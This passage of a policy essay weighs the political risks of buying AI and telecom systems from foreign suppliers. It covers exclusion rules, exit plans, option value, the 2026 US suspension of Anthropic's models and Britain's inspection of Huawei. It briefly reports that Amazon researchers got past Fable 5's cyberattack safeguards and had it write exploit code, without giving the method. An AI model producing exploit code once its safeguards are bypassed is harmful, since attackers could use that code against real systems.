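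The charge that exclusion is a form of punishment is harder to answer, because open-ended criteria let a government exclude a supplier over an unrelated dispute. Critics made this charge in 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute with the company over usage restrictions. Pressure from allies can also distort a decision. Sullivan describes American threats to stop sharing intelligence with countries that put Huawei in their 5G networks. The Defence Committee recommended removing Chinese companies only when the risk is demonstrable. Yet it also thought Britain should have started removing Huawei earlier because of the possible damage to its alliances, a concern that has little to do with what Huawei might do.

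Sullivan accepts that a country may ban a vendor on political or human rights grounds, but thinks that it should admit this, because weak technical claims undermine the experts who make strong ones. Governments can also write the rule before a dispute arises and apply it to every supplier in the same legal position. Australia's guidance does reasonably well by that standard. Section 889 does worse because Congress picked the companies by name, although this tells contractors exactly whom to avoid, which they have to work out themselves under the Australian rule.

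## The case for using several suppliers or building at home

A clear exclusion rule does not help a buyer whose trusted alternative cannot do the job. A third group of writers thinks such a buyer should worry less about whether it can trust the supplier than about whether it could manage without that supplier next month. They think the buyer should take the capable system now and use part of what it gains to prepare to leave the supplier. They agree with Hegseth that delay is harmful and with Gilding that a supplier's government can turn hostile, but they don't think a buyer must stay with the supplier it picks first.

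### Layers of protection

Woodward and Rogoyski write for states that have no company training the most advanced models. They recommend several safeguards, each for a different failure. A second supplier helps if one company withdraws, and choosing one from another producing country helps if one government orders a withdrawal. An open-weight model helps if the buyer loses both suppliers. Running that model in a domestic data centre also protects the buyer from losing a foreign hosting company.

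The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that buyers can easily overestimate how many suppliers they have. Firms that bought Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms. A firm with separate contracts for the cloud and the model still had only one source of the model. Most customers also had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend notice periods in contracts where buyers can get them. Because a contract can't stop a government order, they also want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

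The buyer should store the fallback model's parameters itself and own enough computing power to run it, because a government can close a hosting service as easily as it closed off the original model. This is expensive for large models. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, recommends running it on groups of 64 or more AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, so most agencies would have to share them.

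How well the fallback performs depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with their safeguards switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a less capable model is good enough for sorting security logs or reviewing code, but inadequate for defending against attackers with the newest tools.

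Some states already hedge this way. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea deals with both Washington and Beijing while its 100-trillion-won National Growth Fund helps firms such as LG and Naver develop domestic models. South Korea's position is still fragile, because in 2025 Washington hinted that it might revoke exemptions that South Korean industry relied on. Even the United States hedges, as a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs its national-security agencies to draw on models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

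### The routes between buying and building

Lu and colleagues argue that a government need not choose strictly between buying and building. They arrange the options by cost and control, and each one leaves a different political risk.

| Route | What the buyer gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Call a supplier's model over the internet | The fastest start, with almost no hardware | The supplier can end the service, and data leave the buyer's network |
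| Rent or license a private copy | A stable version on approved machines | The buyer depends on the supplier for renewal and newer versions |
| Connect a bought model to the buyer's own files in a controlled environment | Sensitive records stay under the buyer's control | The buyer still needs the supplier's model |
| Adapt an open-weight model | The buyer holds the parameters and chooses where they run | The buyer inherits whatever the original maker put in |
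| Train a model from scratch | Control over data, values and updates | The chips usually come from abroad, and the project may fail |

They expect governments to use several routes at once, using commercial models for routine tasks and keeping more control over sensitive ones. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public agency, uses the third route to analyse 30,000 customer cases each quarter while keeping the records in its own database.

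Lu and colleagues also advise governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their choice, such as a change in a supplier's prices or policies, or a big improvement in open models. With a trigger like that, the French health ministry would have had to reconsider Microsoft once the five to eight months it had saved had passed.

In military systems, the buyer also needs to keep its own rules when it changes supplier. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, respond to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic by proposing that the state own everything around the model. Their design works in this order:

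1. One or more commercial models analyse the data and return results, never commands.
2. Software that the state owns puts the results into a common format, so that nothing further along depends on one supplier's habits.
3. The same software applies the state's limits, chooses which model gets which task, and switches to a fallback if a model is unavailable.
4. A designated person approves any action that matters, and the system logs the model, its version and the decision.

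The state's limits are built into its own software, so they still apply when it changes models. Wei and Shu want purchasers to ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. This is a better question than whether the supplier seems reliable, because a buyer can test the answer.

Wei and Shu have not tested their design, and nobody else can test it from their description because they keep its inner workings secret. The state's software also cannot make a model do something its maker trained it to refuse. It can only send the task to another model, if a good enough one exists. The state would still need a second supplier, though the design would make one easier to use.

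### What a way out is worth

The worked example shows when using several suppliers or building at home is worth the cost. When *L* + *S* is £300m, the £36m gain is £13.5m less than the expected loss.

Now let the buyer spend £10m on an exit plan. It keeps a copy of an open-weight model, reserves machines to run it, qualifies another supplier and rehearses the move. Suppose that this cuts *L* + *S* to £100m, because the buyer moves more cheaply and its service is down for less time. The expected loss falls to £16.5m, and the result in millions of pounds is

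36 − 10 − 16.5 = 9.5.

The purchase that lost £13.5m now gains £9.5m. If the monthly gains stop when the event happens, it still gains about £6.5m.

The plan cuts the expected loss by £33m, so a buyer already tied to the risky supplier should be willing to pay up to that much for it. A buyer who can still choose the trusted alternative should pay no more than £19.5m, because above that price the trusted alternative is the better deal.

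This calculation treats the exit plan as insurance, which helps after the damage has begun. The plan is worth more if there are warning signs, because the buyer can then leave early. Economists measure this benefit as quasi-option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the measure in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for choices such as whether to develop wild land.

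Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Next year the planner will learn how much the land is worth in each state, but nobody can undo development. If *D* is next year's value with development and *P* is the value without it, and E means the average over everything that might happen, the quasi-option value is

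E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]).

The first term is the planner's expected payoff from choosing after the news, and the second is the expected payoff from choosing before it. The difference is never negative, because a planner who chooses later can always make the choice they would have made earlier.

The same logic applies to investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. Building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory in a 1994 book, and Fisher proved that their option value has the same form as the option value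 for land.

For a buyer of AI, the news might be that relations with the supplier's government have turned hostile. Say the chance of learning this after a year is one in five. Compared with the trusted alternative, staying for two more years is worth £24m if relations remain calm, and loses £60m if they do not. A buyer who cannot leave expects

0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 60 = £7.2m.

A buyer who can switch to the trusted alternative on hearing bad news gains nothing extra in that case but avoids the £60m loss, so its expected gain is 0.8 × £24m = £19.2m. A buyer who cannot switch expects £12m less, so the ability to switch is worth £12m minus the cost of switching.

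The theory usually favors waiting, but a buyer who has to act this month can't wait. Pindyck points out that irreversibility matters less to a decision when there is less time to delay it. Supporters of using several suppliers want the buyer to pay to make the choice reversible, so that it can start now and choose again later.

Two conditions limit the value of keeping options open. First, the news has to come before the damage. The June 2026 order took effect within days, and secret spying may never produce any news. Second, the buyer has to learn something by keeping its options open. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that the original argument assumed that news arrives with time, whatever the planner does. But a buyer of AI learns some things only by using the system, including how much better it really is, which favours starting early.

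The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. By analogy, a buyer with poor estimates of *a* and *L* should improve them before estimating the value of its flexibility.

### Building at home

A state takes this view furthest by training and running its own model. According to Lu and colleagues, it can then decide how the model handles history and politics, inspect the logs, set the price, and keep the service running on isolated machines in an emergency. No foreign company can withdraw the model or quietly change it.

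Satellite navigation shows why states might want an alternative even to an ally's system. The United States could deny the GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to fund its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because the companies that control it answer to shareholders as well as to their governments. But a state that builds an AI model has to keep rebuilding it to keep up, whereas a navigation system that works today will still be useful in ten years.

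By some estimates, the cost of a leading training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a state that matched the leaders this year would have to spend nearly six times as much to match them again in two years. The largest runs are on course to cost more than $1bn by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3bn to $5bn and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, compared with about five megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

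A good model that trails the leaders costs much less to build than a leading one. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6m on the final training run of its V3 model, although Lu and colleagues warn that earlier experiments can bring total computing to as much as four times that of the final run. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch because it already had a public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips.

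Singapore's experience is probably the better guide for most states. Its SEA-LION team began by training two small models from scratch, mainly to learn how. The leading models were growing too fast for it to keep up, so it switched to adapting open models of up to 70 billion parameters to Southeast Asian languages. Its fourth version was smaller, at 27 billion, because users in the region could not afford to run anything larger. Lu and colleagues, some of whom led this work, advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt open models.

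Home-built systems can also work poorly. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and closed it because its advice was unreliable. Building at home rarely eliminates foreign influence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 per cent of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has produced its own models, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for them.

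### Whether the way out works

The £9.5m gain depends on the exit plan working every time. If it fails, the buyer faces the full £300m again. For the purchase to break even, *L* + *S* must average no more than about £157m across all events, so the plan has to work in about 71 per cent of them.

Two suppliers from one country may not reach that figure, because one government can stop both. A rival American lab would have worked as a backup under the June 2026 order, which named only Anthropic. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that other leading American developers have since accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. If more than about three in ten events affect every supplier from the country, adding a second one from there would not make the purchase in the example worthwhile.

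A supplier from another producing country spreads the risk better, but in practice that means pairing an American supplier with a Chinese one. This would lower a European ministry's risk of a cut-off but raise its risk of compelled access or a ban, so the advice to diversify conflicts with the case for exclusion. Running an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines avoids most of this conflict, because the model's maker does not see the ministry's data.

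Standby systems also become outdated. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that hosting companies have been retiring commercial models roughly every 12 months, and that instructions written for one model may not suit the next. A fallback left untouched for a year may therefore need new instructions and tests before it can be used. Automatic switching between suppliers only partly helps. Products that do this usually resend a failed request to another model, and *ContinuityBench* (2026) notes that one vendor, Portkey, describes its guarantees in terms of uptime, not whether a conversation still makes sense after the switch.

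The best evidence on failure to prepare for losing a model comes from software that lost its model for commercial reasons. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied public code changes that moved applications away from models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82 per cent of these moves came after the shutdown date, which the companies had announced in advance. Projects that lost a model twice were no more punctual the second time. Some of the late movers were probably not using their applications, since only 40 per cent of the late changes repaired something that had broken. Still, people who do not prepare for an announced shutdown are unlikely to prepare for a political event that has no set date.

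Kim also found that moves were late about as often in code that already had a layer of software designed to make models interchangeable (70 per cent) as in code without one (72 per cent). Only 3 per cent of the moves were in code with such a layer. This is awkward for Wei and Shu, because it suggests that a replaceable model is no protection unless somebody has the job of replacing it. Longer notice did help. Only 13 per cent of moves were late when OpenAI gave a year's warning, compared with 89 per cent for Anthropic's retirements, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice.

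A deadline makes buyers more likely to neglect the exit plan, because the system can go live without one but not without a contract or security approval. There is little direct evidence that hurried buyers cut the exit plan first, but the French intelligence service renewed a supposedly temporary Palantir contract three times, which fits the pattern. A buyer can guard against this by paying for the exit plan in the original contract and refusing to go live until staff have completed one real switch to the fallback. A ready second supplier also gives the buyer bargaining power before signing. The rehearsal might add a few weeks, but in the worked example each month of delay costs £1m, while going without the plan costs £23m.

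## How often political trouble with a supplier comes true

The worked example assumes that a damaging political event has a 0.5 per cent chance in any month, or about 5.8 per cent in a year. Those who would immediately buy the most capable system think the true figure is close to zero. Gilding and Turnbull think it cannot be estimated from calm years, however many there are. The public record contains a few well-documented events and many more quiet years, and it is hard to estimate a rate from either.

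### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks so that Anthropic could sell it to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13bn in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the suspension to that conversation.

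On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. At 5.21pm the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered people abroad, foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running, as Anthropic told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

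Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on the Tuesday without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The list of partners covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed off until Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day.

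Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Customers had no warning because the talks between officials and Anthropic were private. Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials had given no earlier sign that they saw Fable 5 as a security threat. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, officials told Politico that they had spent about a day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. In the White House version, which IAPP also relays, export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

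A buyer cannot estimate the risk of such an order from the statutes. In May, a lawyer would have had good reasons to put the chance near zero. The Commerce Department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. A customer sued on 23 June.

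The organisations using Mythos 5 probably lost the most. Many were trying to find flaws in their own software before attackers did, a former White House cyber official said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some at Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick to lift the ban. The National Security Agency, America's electronic spy agency, lost its access too, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

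Fable 5's users lost access to the model three days after it went on sale. A firm that adopted it on Tuesday could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 on Saturday. At the worked example's £1m a month, losing the model's advantage for eighteen days costs about £0.6m, plus the nuisance of switching twice. The same order a year later, after hospitals and banks had built systems around the model, would have done far more damage.

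The restored version was also slightly worse for some work because it came with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Opus 4.8 handles the requests that the filter stops.

### Why Washington acted

The motive affects the estimate, because it determines which buyers should expect the next order.

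Officials gave a security reason. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials involved later considered the report that had alarmed them misleading, for much the same reason.

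Others saw the June order as punishment. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who blamed the company's own publicity and argued that a government will eventually believe a firm that keeps describing its product as a weapon.

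Anthropic had also strained relations over who could use Mythos. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, and the company then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the additions included a South Korean telecom firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. According to the same reporting, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The New York Times reported that the agency took no part in the decision.

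If the security reason was the real one, every leading American lab carries a similar risk. OpenAI's experience supports this, since it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners on 26 June after talks with officials. If the quarrel mattered more, the risk belongs mainly to Anthropic, and a buyer could reduce it by choosing a lab on better terms with Washington. In support of this explanation, the government never ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5, even though it had the capability that caused the alarm. Fear of the technology probably started the process and bad relations made it harsher, but no outsider can say how much each contributed.

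Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that Washington did not aim the order at Europeans, though many of them thought it had. Officials first asked for a withdrawal that would have applied to Americans too. They had no quick legal power to stop Americans using an American model, so they used export law, which distinguishes people by nationality. His reading fits the sequence of events well, but it also means that an ally can lose a service without having quarrelled with anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, whatever its alliances.

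Allied politicians reacted within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reported that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong but that failing to diversify afterwards would be a mistake. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that the European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory". In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. French presidential hopefuls from the far left to the far right called for independence from American technology. *Dependence Day?*, a note from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, treats the suspension as the moment the long-discussed "kill switch" became real.

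Speeches are better evidence of alarm than of how likely trouble with a supplier is. Nine days before the order, the Commission published a plan for technological sovereignty that would put a strong European requirement on only about a tenth of cloud contracts. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Oxford professor Sandra Wachter says Europeans had always known about their dependence but had "never really felt" it. European governments knew of the risk and treated it as small in their purchasing rules.

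### Four other withdrawals

**Turkey and the F-35, 2019.** Turkey was a partner in building the F-35, the American stealth fighter, and planned to buy about 100. In December 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials objected for more than a year, saying that the system's radar could be used to learn how to detect the jet. Turkey disputed this and offered to study the question jointly. In June 2019 the acting defence secretary gave Turkey until 31 July to cancel. The first Russian parts arrived on 12 July, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme. Turkey lost the aircraft and, by the Pentagon's estimate, more than $9bn of future manufacturing work.

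Turkey's own second supplier caused the break with its first, which is the danger in pairing an American AI supplier with a Chinese one.

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. About three months later, in May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, and public accounts don't make clear who decided to disconnect him. The court's direct loss was small, but because it investigates powerful states, it could not assume that future losses would be small too.

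**Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, 2025.** On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 of the Israeli army was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. It cited its terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and was not acting on a government order. The report had in effect given Unit 8200 seven weeks' notice, and the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere by then. How much Microsoft's managers had known beforehand is still disputed.

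Ukrainian troops depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of the Kherson region in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian advance, and that soldiers lost communications without warning. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In a separate case, Musk's biographer first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage in Crimea, then accepted Musk's account that it had never been on there and that he had refused to activate it.

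The suppliers in all five cases are American. This is weak evidence on whether American suppliers are riskier than Chinese ones, because American companies supply so much of the technology that Western governments and their allies use. Famous cases are also a poor basis for estimating a rate, because nobody reports the customers whose service continued. Microsoft's two cases are a tiny share of its vast number of public-sector customers. The risk is much higher for a customer under American sanctions, or one whose use of the product has become a scandal. A buyer should look for other customers in a similar political position, though it will usually find very few.

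The cases are more useful for judging how much warning a customer gets. Turkey had over a year, the court about three months and the Israeli unit seven weeks, while the troops near Kherson and Anthropic's customers had none. An exit plan that takes a month to carry out would have helped in three of the five cases.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppliers have also served for many years without a publicly known incident of this kind. Huawei had supplied British networks for about fifteen years when ministers decided to remove it from 5G, and nobody had publicly shown that it had sabotaged anything. Palantir has served French domestic intelligence for ten years, and Microsoft has hosted the French health platform for about six. Nobody has publicly shown that the American government took data in either case. Together these records come to about 31 supplier-years, counting each year of service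 by one supplier as one. A buyer might generously round that up to 40.

Forty clean years sound reassuring, but they rule out surprisingly little. As in the simple model, if each year independently carries a chance *p* of an event, the chance of *n* clean years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that remains plausible, set this equal to 5 per cent and solve. The answer is close to

*p* = 3/*n*,

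which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 40 clean years the upper bound is 7.5 per cent a year, or about 21 per cent over a three-year contract.

| Clean supplier-years | Upper bound per year | Upper bound over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 66% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 4% |

The worked example's rate of 5.8 per cent a year is well under the bound for 40 years. A buyer would need about 250 supplier-years without political trouble to show that the monthly hazard is below 0.1 per cent, the lowest rate considered earlier.

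A buyer who treats the upper bound as a best guess will be too cautious. One old way to make a best guess, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with an event and one without to the record. Forty years without an event then give 1/42, or 2.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the buyer who gains £1m a month should accept the risky supplier as long as an event would cost less than about £500m. At the upper bound of 7.5 per cent, the limit falls to about £154m. If an event would cost £300m, the buyer should therefore accept the supplier using the best guess but refuse it using the upper bound.

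Even the bound is too low for most political risks, because the observations are not independent. Watching five suppliers from one country for eight years gives 40 supplier-years, but if that country's government would move against all five at once, the buyer has only eight observations, and the bound rises to 37.5 per cent a year. Political actions against a supplier also cluster. Within five months of 2026 the American government removed Anthropic's models from federal agencies, designated the company a supply chain risk and restricted its newest products. Once the first action had been taken, the company's earlier clean record was a poor guide to the following month.

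Politics can change before there is much of a record to judge a supplier by. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how Trump ordered a programme in July 2025 to sell American AI to allies, with quicker export licences for the chosen suppliers. Eleven months later his government cut those allies off from a leading American model. Expert judgement was not much more reliable in the case of David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, who told Fortune (2026) on 16 June that the dispute would be over within 48 hours and would flare up again six weeks later. The controls lasted another two weeks.

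The record is weaker still on spying, because a buyer always notices a cut-off but may never learn of compelled access. If only a quarter of cases become public, the upper bound on the yearly rate must be four times as high, so 40 years with no known case would be consistent with a rate of up to 30 per cent a year. This supports Gilding's point about missing evidence, but it does not show that spying is common.

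Adding an event to the count still leaves the rate very uncertain. Crediting Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business with three and a half years each of selling advanced models, which is too long for the latecomers, gives 14 supplier-years. One government-ordered withdrawal in that time is a rate of about 7 per cent a year, close to the worked example's assumption. But with only one event, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 per cent to 34 per cent. Counting OpenAI's restricted launch as a second event would double the estimate. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic itself was warning investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business. This confirms that the hazard is real but does not show how large it is.

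A buyer can do better by estimating a separate rate for each kind of event, since the June suspension did far less damage than the £300m loss in the worked example. At 7 per cent a year, a suspension that costs £0.6m has an expected cost of about £42,000 a year, which is small beside a gain of £12m. If the chance of a permanent cut-off costing £300m is one in a hundred a year, its expected cost is £3m and the risky supplier is still the better buy, but at one in fifteen the expected cost is £20m and the buyer should refuse. Forty years without a permanent cut-off would be compatible with either rate.

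## Whether inspection and safeguards can contain the risk

The chance of a serious event is very uncertain from the public record, but the buyer may be able to lower it by inspecting the product, keeping it away from anything sensitive, or running it where the supplier cannot reach it. Britain tried the first two with Huawei for about a decade.

### Reading Huawei's code

BT, Britain's main telecom operator, had surprised the government by putting Huawei equipment in the core of its network, according to The Strategist. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, or HCSEC, opened in Banbury under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Ernst & Young audited the centre every year for interference from Huawei's head office, and in 2017 and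 2018 it found nothing worse than poor record-keeping and late deliveries.

From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre to the government. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. The centre's work on a product had three main parts:

1. Staff examined the source code, the instructions that Huawei's programmers write.
2. They looked for security flaws and reported them to Huawei and the British operators.
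3. They tried to rebuild the product from the source code and match the result to the software Huawei shipped.

The third step matters because a network runs a binary, which is a translation of the source code that machines can execute. If the binary comes from code other than what the inspectors read, they have learned nothing about the equipment in the network.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) reported that this step was failing. Huawei's process for turning code into software was too disorderly to reliably give the same result twice. After much work by both sides, the centre could rebuild only one of four trial products. The board also found that some products contained security-critical software from other companies that would lose support in 2020, before Huawei planned to retire the products. It concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain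 had sufficiently reduced the risks.

A year later the position had not improved. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), no British operator had been able to install the one product the centre could rebuild. Staff had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems.

The board's best evidence came from two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base stations. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. Programmers had also given unsafe functions the names of safe ones, so the code appeared to follow Huawei's own security rules. The board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding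 practice".

Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, called Huawei's engineering "very, very shoddy" in a BBC interview quoted in The Star's *GCHQ top official says Huawei's engineering is 'very shoddy'* (2019). But the NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. Inspection gave only limited assurance because any capable attacker could exploit the flaws, and because nobody could show that the code inspected in Banbury matched the code running in the network.

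Bad engineering also makes deliberate sabotage harder to recognise. If a product has hundreds of accidental flaws, an intelligence agency could add one more and it would look like another mistake. The centre's failure to find a backdoor was therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

The board defended the centre, arguing that finding so many defects showed that the system was working. Because Britain understood the flaws in its existing equipment fairly well, the NCSC could tell Huawei how to fix them in an emergency. Gilding, who had helped to write Australia's failed safeguards, drew the opposite conclusion from the same reports. He pointed to the problem of updates, and argued that even security-cleared staff would struggle to spot malware from a skilled intelligence agency while the network was down and customers were complaining.

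The board's defence is fair on carelessness, since few customers of any supplier know as much about their equipment as Britain learned about Huawei's. Gilding has the better case on malice, because after eight years a centre with 38 specialists and full cooperation on access still couldn't confirm that the code it inspected was the code running on the equipment.

Inspection also did not make Huawei fix the problems that inspectors found. The British authorities first demanded proper control of software versions in 2010. In 2016 the centre described many of the problems that the board later reported, and Huawei rejected its findings. The company later promised to spend $2bn over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan. The board's 2020 report again gave only limited assurance, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. A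 buyer in a hurry would have had to install the equipment long before the inspectors could vouch for it.

Britain's years of inspecting Huawei's products could not establish whether new ones made with different technology were safe. American sanctions in May 2020 made it very unlikely that Huawei could keep using American technology to design and make its chips. The NCSC (2020) warned operators that Huawei would have to use new tools that British inspectors knew nothing about, which could make oversight "potentially impossible". The NCSC withdrew its support for new 5G equipment affected by the sanctions, and Britain decided to remove Huawei from 5G.

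### Keeping the vendor out of the core

Britain's second safeguard did not require anyone to understand Huawei's code. It limited where the equipment could go. The core of a mobile network checks who users are, routes their calls and data, and bills them. The edge consists of the radios and other equipment that connect phones to the core. The NCSC's advice of January 2020 set these limits for high-risk vendors:

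- They should supply none of the core functions, and none of the systems that manage, monitor or secure a network.
- In 5G they should supply no more than 35 per cent of an operator's base station sites, and carry no more than 35 per cent of its traffic.
- An operator should never use two of them in the same network.
- Their equipment should stay away from sensitive government networks and from certain sites that matter to national security.

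The agency chose the 35 per cent cap to balance the danger of a high-risk vendor against the danger of having too few suppliers. Gilding saw the cap as an admission that the safeguards might not work, and asked which parts of the network Britain was prepared to put at greater risk.

A cap limits disruption more than it limits spying, because people move between sites. If Huawei's equipment stopped working, an operator that had kept to the cap would lose about a third of its 5G traffic instead of all of it. But if 35 per cent of sites use Huawei equipment and are scattered at random, a person whose phone connects through five sites in a day has an 88 per cent chance of using at least one of them (1 − 0.65⁵). Strong encryption should still protect most of what that person sends, as Gilding accepts, although he warns that people often implement it badly.

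The main dispute was whether 5G networks would still have a core separate from the edge. Australian ministers had expected the distinction to fade gradually. Mike Burgess, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, went further in his *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner* (2018), saying that the distinction "collapses in 5G networks", so a threat anywhere would threaten the whole network. He advised excluding high-risk vendors entirely.

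A 5G trial in Auckland soon appeared to contradict Burgess. Huawei and the operator Spark connected Huawei radios to a core made by the American firm Cisco, with each component isolated. When iTWire's *CommsWire* (2018) asked about the contradiction, the Directorate replied that Burgess had meant "mature" 5G networks, iTWire reported in December 2018. His claim was therefore a forecast, which the trial could not disprove.

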